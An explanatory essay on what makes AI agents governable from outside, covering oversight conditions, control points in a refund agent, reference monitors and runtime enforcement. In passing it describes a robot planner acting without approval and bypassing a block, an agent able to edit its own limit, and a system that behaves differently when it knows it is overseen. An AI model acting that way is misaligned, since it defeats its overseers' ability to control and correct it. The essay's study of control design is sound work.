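# What makes an AI system governable from outside

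## What does it mean for an AI system to be governable?

An AI system is governable to the extent that an authority outside it can see what it is doing, change or limit what it does, and stop it in time. Engineers have long expected the same of power stations and aircraft. This matters more for AI as systems move from answering questions to taking actions. A person still decides whether to send a letter that a program has drafted, but when the program itself sends the letter, pays the invoice and updates the accounts, whoever is responsible for the result needs a way to intervene while it runs.

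### Models, agents and the people around them

Most current AI systems are built around a model, usually a neural network, which is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. The numbers that determine how it does this are called weights. A training procedure adjusts them over a vast number of examples until the outputs score well. Because nobody chooses the weights individually, even the people who trained a model often cannot explain what a particular weight does. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy, run and alter the model. Some companies publish their weights so that others can do this, and these are called open weights.

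A model by itself only computes. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, feeds it input, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is output in an agreed format that names an action and its details. For example, an online shop might use an AI system to handle refunds. When a customer reports a broken lamp, the scaffold puts the message, the order record and the shop's refund rules into the model's input. The model outputs a tool call for a refund of 40 euros, and the scaffold passes it to the payment service, which sends the money. The refund is an effect, meaning a change in the world, as distinct from the computation that led to it. People call a system an agent when it repeats this process many times, with the result of each action going back into the model's input.

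The provider is the company that develops and supplies the model, and the deployer is the shop, which puts it to use. Either can govern the refund system, as can an auditor, a regulator or a court. All of these are outside authorities because they are separate from the system they govern. They differ greatly in what they can change directly. The provider can retrain the weights. The shop usually cannot, but it can rewrite the scaffold or remove the payment tool in an afternoon. A regulator normally cannot make any of these changes itself and has to order one of the two companies to act.

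### Governable by whom, and in what use

How governable an AI system is therefore depends on the system, who is trying to govern it, and what it is used for. The system is highly governable for the shop, which can cap refunds at 50 euros and switch the whole system off. It is barely governable for a consumer regulator that learns of a fault from complaints two months later. The use matters as much as the authority. If the model only suggests refunds, a clerk can refuse each one, but if it approves ten thousand overnight, the shop can still switch it off but may do so too late.

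Governability is different from safety and alignment. Safety is about harm, so a toy robot too weak to hurt anyone is safe even if it has no off switch and responds to no command. Alignment is about the fit between what a system pursues and what people want from it. A refund agent that applied a shop's policy perfectly would be aligned, but it would be hard to govern if the shop had no way to change the policy it applied.

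An AI system can be explainable, auditable or corrigible without being governable from outside. A system is explainable if people can understand why it gave the output it gave. A ten-line rule burned into the chips of a million thermostats is explainable, but its maker cannot change it. A system is auditable if people can reconstruct afterwards what it did and on whose authority. A trading program that logs every order can still lose the firm's money in the two seconds before anyone opens the log. A system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown rather than resist them. A corrigible agent running from a stolen copy of its weights, on a server nobody can find, would comply with a shutdown order, but nobody could deliver one.

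### The Pentagon's principle

The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave an early official definition in its *AI Principles* of October 2019. It recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It said a governable system should fulfil its intended function, be able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if it shows unintended behaviour, escalatory or otherwise.

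The U.S. Department of Defense adopted the five principles in February 2020. The adopted text, in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, stays close to the Board's draft, but it replaces "harm or disruption" with the broader "consequences" and drops the words "human or automated", so it doesn't specify whether a person or another program shuts the system down.

This principle contains two rather different demands. The first is that the system detect and avoid unintended consequences, and a system that does this well is reliable or safe no matter who is in charge. Only the second, the disengagement clause, gives an outside authority something to do. The Board combined the two because it expected AI systems to fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and held that scale, speed and cost make it impossible to keep a human in the loop all the time. So it asked designers to catalogue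 the ways a system can fail, to build for isolation or graceful failure, and to make systems safe to interrupt "where appropriate". A system should also detect when it has left the domain of its intended use, and then either turn to a human operator for guidance or halt.

The Board did not insist on a complete off switch. A footnote explains that the department might already use non-AI systems that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. (A missile in its last seconds of flight would be one example.) The Board also called worries about systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable", and said it chose its wording with both considerations in mind. A weapon can therefore satisfy the principle even if nobody can recall it during part of its use. The principle also doesn't specify an authority, a time limit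 or a test, so two officers could both quote it correctly and still disagree about whether a particular drone is governable.

It is uncertain how far the governable principle binds anyone today. When the U.S. Department of Defense revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, it required systems with AI capabilities to be consistent with the five principles. But Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes a January 2026 strategy that omits the ethical use of AI and requires "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts, though it does not explicitly withdraw the older preference for meaningful human control. Something like the governable principle returned in June, when a presidential memorandum called for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable", as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues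 AI National Security Directive*. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) cites an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledge that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines.

### Seven dimensions for robots

A principle in this form gives nobody a number. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, an unreviewed preprint, tried to supply one for robots. They define governance as the measurable ability of a running system to enforce limits on what it may do, recover from failures, stay within its rules when circumstances or software versions change, support timely human override and leave a record that others can audit. Their benchmark splits this into seven dimensions:

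- Unauthorised use of capabilities. The robot opens a door that is off limits under its current permissions.
- Runtime drift. Sensors or connections degrade, and the robot carries on as if nothing had happened.
- Recovery. After a failed grasp it retries again and again without escalating the problem.
- Policy portability. A rule that held in simulation fails in a public space.
- Upgrade safety. A new version of one skill silently breaks a chain of actions that relied on the old one.
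- Human override. The operator intervenes, and the intervention takes effect too late.
- Audit completeness. Nobody can establish afterwards who authorised an action.

In one worked example, a kitchen robot has to move a mug from the counter to the table, but another object hides the mug. The robot is able to open a cabinet and search there, but it needs a supervisor's approval first. One planner (the software that chooses the robot's actions) opens the cabinet without approval and finishes the job. Another requests approval, gets it after 1.2 seconds, then opens the cabinet and finishes the job. Both planners get full marks on a conventional benchmark. Under governance scoring, the first planner's capability score falls to 0.58 because one of its four calls was unauthorised and it bypassed one block, while the second planner scores 1.0.

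Qin and colleagues argue that governability differs from safety. A robot that refuses most tasks avoids most hazards, but it may still give its operator no chance to intervene in time, ignore a change of software version and leave no usable record. A robot can also work smoothly and hurt nobody while constantly exceeding its permissions. The distinction seems conceptually sound, but there is little evidence so far on whether it makes a difference in factories and homes.

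The benchmark has been run only in simulation. It tested four planners over 125 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The first planner chooses actions only to finish the task. The second rates each candidate action by how feasible it appears, and the third writes short programs that chain the robot's skills together. These two are simplified imitations of published systems, SayCan and Code as Policies respectively. The fourth is the first planner with a governance filter added, which checks permissions, software versions and signs of drift, limits the scope of recovery and keeps a log.

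| Planner | Tasks completed | Restricted skills, share of calls | Human overrides detected | Overall governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 89.6% | 34.1% | 0% | 0.577 |
| Feasibility-rating | 89.6% | 4.7% | 0% | 0.723 |
| Program-writing | 88.0% | 34.1% | 56% | 0.636 |
| Task-only with filter | 69.6% | 0% | 100% | 0.944 |

(The share of restricted calls comes from the 25 scenarios on permissions, the override figure from the 25 on human intervention.)

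The filtered planner's lead is expected because its filter contains nearly the same list of things that the benchmark scores. The other three rows are more informative because their task results are almost identical but their governance scores are far apart. The feasibility-rating planner did fairly well by accident, since forbidden skills often lay outside its training and it therefore rated them infeasible and didn't use them. It does not represent permission, so it would presumably have kept using a skill it had mastered even if the operator had forbidden it. It also detected none of the supervisor's overrides.

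The filter reduces task completion by 20 percentage points. Nearly half of that drop comes from the override scenarios, in which a supervisor tells the robot to stop or change course, and a robot that obeys will often leave the original task unfinished. All four planners scored close to 1 on recovery, which the paper attributes to scenarios that were too easy on that point. The paper does not test policy portability or fleets of robots, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in deployment.

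Qin and colleagues say that governability both belongs to the system and emerges from its surroundings. A benchmark can measure how a system behaves under controlled disturbance, but not whether the organisation around it has the processes and people to deploy it responsibly. The benchmark requires much more of the machine than the Pentagon's principle does. It covers permissions, upgrades and records as well as a way to switch the machine off, and it measures how long an override takes. Both leave out almost everything about the person who operates the switch.

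### What the overseer has to bring

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what an overseer would need to achieve it. In their peer-reviewed conference paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. A stop button with a broken wire gives no causal power, and neither does a procedure in which everyone routinely ignores the overseer's objections.

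Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, which risk is imminent, and what the available interventions would do. This knowledge need not be perfect. For example, it is enough to know that a robot arm is about to hit a colleague and where the stop button is.

Self-control is the overseer's ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep takes it away, and boredom can too, for example when monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that no normal person could stay focused.

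An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Suppose a racist is in charge of the admissions program and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has full causal power, knowledge and self-control, but his oversight makes matters worse because his intentions are wrong.

Sterz and colleagues note that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to a standard account of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This is awkward for organisations that appoint a human overseer mainly to have somebody to blame, because on this account a person with no working means of intervention is neither effective nor morally responsible for the outcome.

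Engineers can build in only part of this. The paper lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and five are features of technical design: options to intervene, adaptability, understandability, readable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of the cases worth reviewing. All five affect the overseer's causal power or epistemic access, but none affects self-control or intentions. Those depend on the person and the job, through factors such as conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and conflicts of role. A hospital could buy a diagnostic system with excellent controls and still have poor oversight if it leaves the task to one tired doctor who also has to clear the waiting list.

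The division is not clean. Training and expertise help an overseer understand a system and work its controls, but time pressure can undermine both, since an overseer can hardly use an override that is available for only a split second. The system also affects the overseer. People tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, which is known as automation bias, so a very reliable system can make its overseer less attentive. The paper adds that its assignment of factors to conditions is conceptual and that parts of it need considerable empirical work.

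European law divides the conditions between companies in a similar way. In the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act that Sterz and colleagues examined, the provider of a high-risk system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system in a safe state. These duties correspond to causal power and epistemic access. The deployer must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act has almost no counterpart to the condition on intentions, since it regulates conduct and relies on penalties to align motives.

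Whether human oversight works at all is contested. Sterz and colleagues report mixed evidence in which some operators caught a machine's errors, some accepted them, and some overruled correct outputs. Some critics want proof that people can oversee a given kind of system before any law relies on them to do it. The four conditions help to locate a failure, though they do not settle that argument. For example, the fault lies in the system's governability if an overseer missed an error because the screen did not show it, but not if the overseer was asleep.

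### Observability and controllability

Epistemic access and causal power resemble two older concepts, observability and controllability, from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. A system is observable if engineers can work out its internal state from its outputs, measured over a period of time. It is controllable if a sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman found a test for each property that requires only a little matrix arithmetic.

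Take a system with two state variables. At every step x₁ shrinks by 10% and receives the controller's input u. Meanwhile x₂ grows by 10%, receives no input, and has no meter attached to it:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.1 x₂(t)

In the refund example, x₁ might be the average refund size, which the shop watches and adjusts, and x₂ might be the number of people who have learned a wording that always gets a refund.

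The matrix A holds the growth factors, with rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 1.1). The column B, which shows where the input enters, is (1, 0). Kalman's test for two variables puts B next to AB, the effect of an input one step later. Here AB is (0.9, 0), so the matrix [B, AB] has rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0). Its rank, the number of independent directions among its columns, is 1, but controlling both variables requires a rank of 2. The second row is zero because the input never affects x₂. If x₂ starts at 1, it reaches 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty, whatever the input. The test for observability has the same form. The meter reads only x₁, so the measurement row C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.9, 0). Stacking these rows also gives a matrix of rank 1, so an operator who sees a steady x₁ cannot tell that x₂ is growing.

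Small changes to the equations can make the system observable but not controllable, or controllable but not observable. Suppose that a tenth of x₂ leaks into x₁ at each step. CA becomes (0.9, 0.1), the rank rises to 2, and the operator can now calculate x₂ from the readings of x₁. AB is still (0.9, 0), so she can track the growth exactly but cannot affect it. Suppose instead that the leak runs from x₁ into x₂. The input now reaches x₂ through x₁, so the system is controllable, but the operator can no longer learn anything about x₂ from the meter. A failed test does not always matter. If no input could reach x₂ but it shrank by 10% a step, the operator would not need to control it, because it would die away by itself.

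These ideas can only guide thinking about AI systems. Kalman's test needs known, fixed, linear equations. Nobody has such equations for an agent that reads customers' messages and spends money, and the provider may replace the model next month. The test also gives a yes or no answer, while governability comes in degrees. A yes means only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists. Somebody still has to find it, and the harm may happen before they do.

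Control theory and AI oversight also differ, less obviously, in what counts as observing and controlling a system. A provider can record every intermediate number in a neural network and set every weight to any value, so by the engineer's standard it observes and controls the model's inner workings completely. Yet it may be unable to tell from those numbers why the model recommended a refund, or which weights would make it stop. Sterz and colleagues ask for knowledge that a person can act on, which a complete set of measurements may not provide. Finally, x₂ grows at the same rate whether or not anyone is trying to limit it, whereas an AI system may behave differently because it has information about its own oversight. Corrigibility concerns this possibility, which Kalman's equations have no term for.

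## Where in an AI system is the decision made?

Kalman's test depends on knowing where the operator's input enters the system. With an AI system, the operator has to work this out by tracing an action from its origins to its effect. A control point is any place along the way where an outside authority can change what happens next. The decision layer is the part or parts of the system where one action is selected over the alternatives. A thermostat has a single dial, and turning it changes the decision directly. The shop's refund agent has at least nine control points, and several of them change only what follows from the decision.

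### One refund, nine control points

A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, and a few seconds later the shop's AI system refunds her 40 euros. The training data was the first influence on that decision. The provider collected an enormous amount of text, including examples of shop assistants apologising, arguing and giving refunds. Training then set the model's weights, first so that it predicted this text well, and afterwards so that it produced answers that people rated highly. If the raters liked obliging answers, the model will lean towards granting refunds, although nobody wrote a rule about them.

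The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, and only the input changes from one customer to the next. The scaffold gives the model one long text that begins with the system prompt, a standing instruction from the shop such as "offer a replacement before a refund". The retrieved documents (the order record and the refund rules) and the customer's message come after it. The customer and whoever keeps the order records therefore both write part of the text that the decision is based on.

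The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs the model then draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose, in a simplified case, that the model gives a refund a probability of 70% and a handover to a clerk 30%. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the agent pays, on average, 70 out of 100 customers who send the same complaint. At T = 0.5, the two probabilities become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling, and the agent pays about 84. As T approaches 0, it pays all 100, so a setting that has nothing to do with refunds can change the outcome for 30 customers.

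In this case the draw produces a tool call for a 40-euro refund with the reason "damaged". The scaffold checks whether the agent has permission to make refunds of that size and passes the call to the payment system. The payment system has its own limits and might, for example, send refunds only to the card used for the purchase.

A change at one of these points can alter what the agent prefers, what it knows, or only what it can carry out. Preference here means only a tendency to choose one action over another given the same information. The times below are rough and differ between companies.

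| Control point | Who can change it | How fast | What the change alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider | Months, at the next training run | Preferences and knowledge |
| Training | Provider | Weeks to months | Mainly preferences |
| Weights | Provider, or anyone with a copy | Hours to days for light retraining | Preferences and knowledge, often with side effects |
| System prompt | Shop | Minutes | Preferences and knowledge, in this deployment only |
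| Retrieved documents | Shop, and in part the customer | Minutes | Knowledge |
| Sampling | Provider, or the shop if the provider offers the setting | Seconds | How often the agent takes its likeliest option |
| Scaffold | Shop | Hours to days | What it can carry out, and what information it receives |
| Tool permissions | Shop | Minutes | Only what it can carry out |
| Payment system | Payment company, or the shop through its account settings | Minutes to weeks | Only what it can carry out |

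The controls that change an agent's preferences most deeply are slow and imprecise, and most of them belong to the provider. The shop has more exact controls, but they act near the end of the chain. If the shop lowers the refund limit to 30 euros, the agent will still be just as inclined to pay 40, and it may keep proposing that amount.

The shop can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, and the prompt does affect what the agent prefers, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that it only makes some actions less likely. An agent instructed never to send emails will send fewer of them, but the instruction does not block any email the model still proposes. This matters at scale, because a prompt that cuts wrongful refunds from one in a hundred approvals to one in ten thousand still lets about one through on a night with ten thousand approvals.

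It is often hard to tell which control point is at fault. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) describes a customer who persuaded a customer-service agent to grant a refund against company policy. The customer then left a glowing public review, and the agent began granting refunds more freely. Amla is an executive at Kyndryl, which sells help with such problems, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. The repair would depend on how the review affected the agent. If the scaffold had stored the review in the agent's memory, the agent's operator could delete the entry. If the operator had used reviews as a training signal, the new tendency would be in the weights, and deleting the review would not remove it.

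An airline passenger's complaint from August 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which part of an AI system made a decision. *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that she asked Delta's AI agent to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The agent confirmed this, but her receipt showed that Delta had cancelled both flights and returned all 32,400 miles. The post suggests that either the agent submitted a cancellation of the whole ticket, or Delta's ticketing software treated a narrower request as one. Correcting the model would help only in the first case. This is one customer's account, and the blog's explanation is a guess, but nobody could tell from the conversation alone where the error occurred.

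### Four ways to automate a refund

The shop could also automate refunds without an agent by writing explicit rules, such as paying every claim under 50 euros that arrives within 30 days of delivery. The decision would then be made in a line or two of code. The shop could read the code, change it and predict what every customer would get.

Alternatively, the shop could train a classifier, a model that only gives each claim a score, such as the estimated probability of fraud. Claims that score above a threshold go to a clerk. The decision now lies partly in the weights, which produce the score in a way nobody can easily read, and partly in the threshold, which is a single number. The shop can't say why a claim scored 0.7, but it can quickly lower the threshold and use past claims to estimate how many more the clerk will have to review.

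Many companies combine a learned model with rules that turn its score into an action. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a payment with a risk score of 0.72, below the review threshold of 0.75, that goes through and later proves fraudulent. The score may have been wrong, or the threshold may have been too high for payments of this type. Different departments are often responsible for the two. The error may also come from a database. In another of the paper's examples, the model and the threshold both work as designed, but a payment that should have scored 0.85 scores 0.62 because the customer's history is out of date.

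An agent chooses which records to look up, whether to ask for a photograph, how much to offer and when to stop. Each choice changes the input to the next, so there is no single score to set a threshold on.

In an unreviewed paper, Solozobov, an independent researcher, compares these four kinds of system by how much of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision each produces without extra instruments. He lists six items of evidence: the information available at the time, the logic applied to it, the boundary at which the outcome would have changed, signs of the decision's quality, a record of overrides and escalations, and a tamper-evident record of the timing.

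| Kind of system | Items produced by construction | Score | Score with half credit for partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Learned model with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Classifier with a human reviewer | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Group of agents | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

A more automated system can provide more evidence. The combined system doesn't need a human reviewer, yet it scores higher than the classifier that has one. Its rules record which threshold a case crossed and why it went to a person, whereas a reviewer's reasons for stepping in are largely discretionary.

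Solozobov assigned these scores by reasoning about typical designs, not by examining running systems. He calls the score a starting point set by the architecture, not a measure of how well anyone governs the system. At least one rating also depends on the assessor's access to the model. The classifier gets full credit for its logic because its weights are on file and it gives the same output for the same input. Much the same would be true of a language model if its owner kept the weights and recorded the random draws, but not for a shop that rents the model over the internet. The agents' poor rating on this item is therefore partly due to the shop renting its model.

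The score of zero applies only to groups of agents in which one, the orchestrator, divides the work among the others. Solozobov excludes single agents with a fixed set of tools, so he doesn't score the refund agent as described so far. But suppose the shop expands it into a group, with an orchestrator that receives the complaint about the lamp. One agent examines the photograph, another reviews the customer's history, and a third, rented from a different company, proposes a refund amount. Solozobov argues that three things break in a system like this.

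He calls the first "decision diffusion". The photo agent reports damage consistent with shipping, the history agent reports a loyal customer, the third agent proposes refunding the full price, and the orchestrator combines these and issues the refund. No single step contains the decision to refund 40 euros, so an auditor has to reconstruct a tree of smaller decisions.

The evidence is also scattered. Each agent keeps records in its own format, with no shared case number, and some records are lost when the task ends. The payment log shows that the money went out, but the reasons for authorising the payment may have existed only in a prompt that the scaffold has since discarded.

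Finally, responsibility becomes unclear. The orchestrator is nominally in charge but has little information about how the other agents reached their results, and each of those agents controls its own part without the wider context. The people behind the agents, who may work for several companies, can all truthfully say that they did not decide the refund.

Solozobov proposes linked records that show what each agent was asked to do, within what limits, and what it produced. He estimates that these would improve four of the six items, though none to full marks, and would still not capture the logic or the boundary. Every supplier would also have to cooperate. An agent's stated reasons may be rationalisations that played no part in its choice, so he wants them backed by checks by ordinary software.

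His diagnosis seems right about reconstructing a decision, but it seems to matter less for preventing one. However many agents contribute to the refund, the money leaves through one payment account, where the shop can set a limit.

### Code as law, and weights as something else

The idea that a system's design determines who can govern it is older than AI agents. In *Code v2*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2006) made this argument about the internet. He defines regulability as a government's capacity to regulate behaviour within its proper reach, and treats it as a matter of degree. His main example compares two university networks of the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. At Harvard, people had to register their machines first, and the university could trace what each machine did. Behaviour was easier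 to control at Harvard because of the software and hardware that granted access, so Lessig concludes that regulability is "a function of design."

Lessig argues that people mistake how a technology happens to work for how it must work. To regulate well, he says, an authority needs to know who someone is, where they are and what they are doing. The early internet offered no simple way to find out any of these, but Harvard added a layer of control on top of it. The online service CompuServe did something similar after Bavaria ordered it in 1995 to remove pornography from its servers. The company first objected that it could only remove the material for the whole world, then built a filter that worked country by country.

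Lessig was writing about people who use a network. An AI agent is both the system an authority wants to regulate and the one that acts, so his argument applies to it only if somebody can find the part of the design that produces its behaviour. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) doubt that this is possible with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In *When code isn't law*, they argue that nobody can directly analyse or specify such a system, or audit it against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training and not from intentional design. A programmer can shorten the claim period in the rule-based refund system from 30 days to 14 by changing one number, but the agent's weights contain no such number because very many of them contribute to every answer.

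*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) gives another argument against the slogan "code is law". A learned model is statistical and its results are unpredictable, whereas the slogan assumes that code consists of if/then rules, like statutes. Randomness seems a smaller obstacle than the lack of such rules. With the temperature close to zero, the refund agent would give nearly the same answer every time, but its weights would still contain no rule that a regulator could read.

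Judge and colleagues still want an expert agency to regulate AI, adapting a model that has worked in aviation and nuclear power. Policymakers would contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into designs that engineers can prove safe. The proposed tools include licences, compulsory disclosure of training data, formal verification and the ability to intervene quickly.

Their objection applies to only part of the refund agent, because the scaffold, the permissions and the payment system are ordinary code. A 50-euro limit takes one line of code, as does a rule that each order gets at most one refund. But if the code checks each payment separately, two 30-euro refunds on the same order will both pass, even though their total exceeds the limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes the general point that when a rule depends on earlier steps, only a check during operation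 can enforce it.

Legislators can write rules for this part of a system too. From 1 January, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A business can meet most of this requirement with a button, a timer and enough staff, whichever model it uses. As with Lessig's Harvard network, this adds a layer of control without redesigning the system underneath.

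Other rules are harder to move into the scaffold. Suppose the shop wants refunds only for goods that arrived damaged. The code can require the word "damaged" in the tool call, but the model wrote that word, so the code is only checking the model's claim. A rule against treating customers worse for poor spelling is harder still, because it concerns how the model weighs a message, and no single payment would reveal a breach. An auditor could send the agent a thousand pairs of complaints, each pair differing only in spelling, and compare the results. That might show that the model is biased, but not which weights to change. So Lessig's argument holds for rules whose terms ordinary code can check without relying on the model, and Judge and colleagues' objection holds where only the model makes the judgement.

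### A policy that touches none of these points

A company can have a clear policy that never reaches its AI system. A shop might adopt a written rule that refunds over 50 euros need a manager's approval, have the board sign it and train the staff on it. If nobody puts the rule into the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the scaffold or the permissions, the shop's AI agent will go on making 80-euro refunds without approval.

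*Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such retroactive policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. In April 2025, a support bot at the coding company Cursor made the opposite mistake, telling a developer that each subscription was limited to one device when no such restriction existed.

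The tribunal's ruling did not change any control point either. It left the airline to find out what to change, which works if it can turn a ruling into a change in the system.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) offers a test for when a written rule can become a check on a running agent. The relevant event must be observable before the agent acts, the rule must be definite enough to apply, the business must be able to tolerate the interruption, and a later review must be too late to help. The requirement that a manager approve refunds over 50 euros passes easily, since the amount is in the tool call, the rule is a comparison, a short wait does little harm, and the shop may never recover the money. "Treat customers fairly" fails because it isn't definite enough. The paper assigns such norms to other layers, such as system design or later audits, so they can still be useful.

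Many companies may lack even the checks that are feasible. An opinion piece from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, claims that most enterprise AI deployments can log actions but cannot stop them before they happen. It cites no survey, but it usefully distinguishes where software judges an action from where it can block one. For example, flagging a refund as fraudulent has no effect if the payment still goes through.

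If policies work only through the control points they reach, one could make the stronger claim that outside governance works only as far as its controls reach the decision layer. A control reaches the decision layer if it changes which action the system selects, not merely whether that action succeeds. *Think Before You Act* (2026) leans this way. It observes that existing enforcement tools intercept an agent's actions only after the agent has finished reasoning, and proposes building governance into the reasoning itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that an agent left to consult the rules itself may skip them, so only a check that every action must pass can give guarantees that others can verify.

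The shop's spending limit is a counterexample to the strong claim. It stops every refund over 50 euros, regardless of what the model outputs and even if no one understands its weights. Defenders of the claim can reply that the limit controls the size of a refund but not the decision about who deserves one. If a customer asks for 40 euros for a lamp that was never broken, the limit doesn't apply, and the outcome depends on the model.

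## Is it enough to control what a system does without reaching how it decides?

A control like the shop's spending limit works whichever model issues the refunds, which makes it appealing to check only what an AI system does and not how it decides. Computer security researchers have worked with checks of this kind for more than fifty years, and they have some fairly exact results about which rules such checks can enforce.

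### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force was studying how people with different security clearances could share one computer without being able to trust all the programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, described a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and files and allows or refuses each access. Programs must not be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Engineers call it complete mediation when every effect has to pass a check.

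The shop could fail on any of these counts. If the agent can also issue gift vouchers and the voucher code never calls the payment check, a 2,000-euro voucher could go out despite the limit. If the limit sits in a settings file that the agent's own tools can edit, the check isn't tamper-proof. The check would fail on size if it were a second language model that judged whether each payment looked reasonable. Even if that model did well in tests, nobody could read it the way a programmer can read a twenty-line check in a few minutes.

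Operating systems have long used reference monitors. Microsoft built Windows NT around one, though it is unclear whether anyone has independently verified it. The design is attractive for AI because the monitor needs no information about why a program requests a file, so it works the same way for a spreadsheet as for a neural network.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor in this tradition watches one run of a program, step by step, and can halt it. As Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The term is technical here and does not mean freedom from harm. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the breach. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule P, then for some step i

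σ₁σ₂…σᵢτ ∉ P for every possible continuation τ.

Basin (2012) adds, in summarising the result, that the sequence of the system's actions must contain enough information to tell whether a run complies.

Suppose the shop starts selling furniture and raises its limit to 500 euros per payment. A customer claims 1,200 euros for a wardrobe, and the agent pays it as three payments of 400. A monitor that checks each payment separately allows all three, but one that keeps a running total for each order refuses the second because it would bring the total to 800, so the shop pays out 400 euros instead of 1,200. The new rule, at most 500 euros per order, is a safety property because the total passes 500 at a definite step.

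Other rules that the shop might want are harder.

| Rule | Can a halting monitor on payments enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 500 euros per payment | Yes | The amount is in the tool call |
| At most 500 euros per order | Yes | It needs one stored number per order |
| Pay every valid claim eventually | No | No step ever settles that the agent has failed to pay |
| Pay every valid claim within 14 days | No | The breach is definite, but the monitor cannot stop the clock |
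| Treat customers alike whatever their spelling | No | A breach shows only when someone compares several runs |
| Pay only honest claims | No | Honesty does not appear in the messages or tool calls |

Basin refined Schneider's result by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, a distinction the 14-day rule illustrates. Halting the agent would make things worse, because it could then pay no refunds. Other theorists had already proved that a monitor that can also suppress actions or insert its own can enforce all safety properties and some others. The shop's monitor could, for example, send any outstanding refund itself on the thirteenth day. But it would then have to determine which claims are valid, so the shop would have built a second refund system.

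The rule "Pay only honest claims" fails for a different reason. A dishonest payment happens at a definite step, but two customers could send the same message with identical photographs, one showing a lamp that arrived broken and the other a neighbour's broken lamp. The monitor receives the same record from both, so it has to treat them alike.

The shop can change the rule to one that the monitor can check. The payment gate can enforce "Pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned lamp." Under this rule, honest customers have to go to the post office and wait a week, and a customer who breaks the lamp before returning it still gets paid. Much of the practical work of governing effects is finding substitute rules like this one and deciding whether their errors are tolerable.

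### Two boundaries

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), an unreviewed paper from the company Mashin, describes what happens when mediation is incomplete. Every system that acts has an expressiveness boundary around the effects it can produce and a governance boundary around the effects that rules cover. Different teams usually draw the two boundaries, so they rarely match. The shop's unchecked vouchers are an ungoverned capability, which McCann calls risk. If the shop's policy also forbids refunds in cryptocurrency, which the agent cannot make, he calls that rule theatre. It prevents nothing and may give managers a false sense of coverage.

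He proposes "coterminous governance", in which the two boundaries are identical. A system meets this standard if every effect it can express passes through a governance boundary and its basic operations still suffice for its intended computations. Without the second requirement, a system that could do nothing would qualify. To meet the standard, designers remove the program's ability to act directly. It can only compute and output a directive, a structured request such as "refund order 1873, 40 euros", which a separate component checks and carries out. The refund agent's tool calls already have this form.

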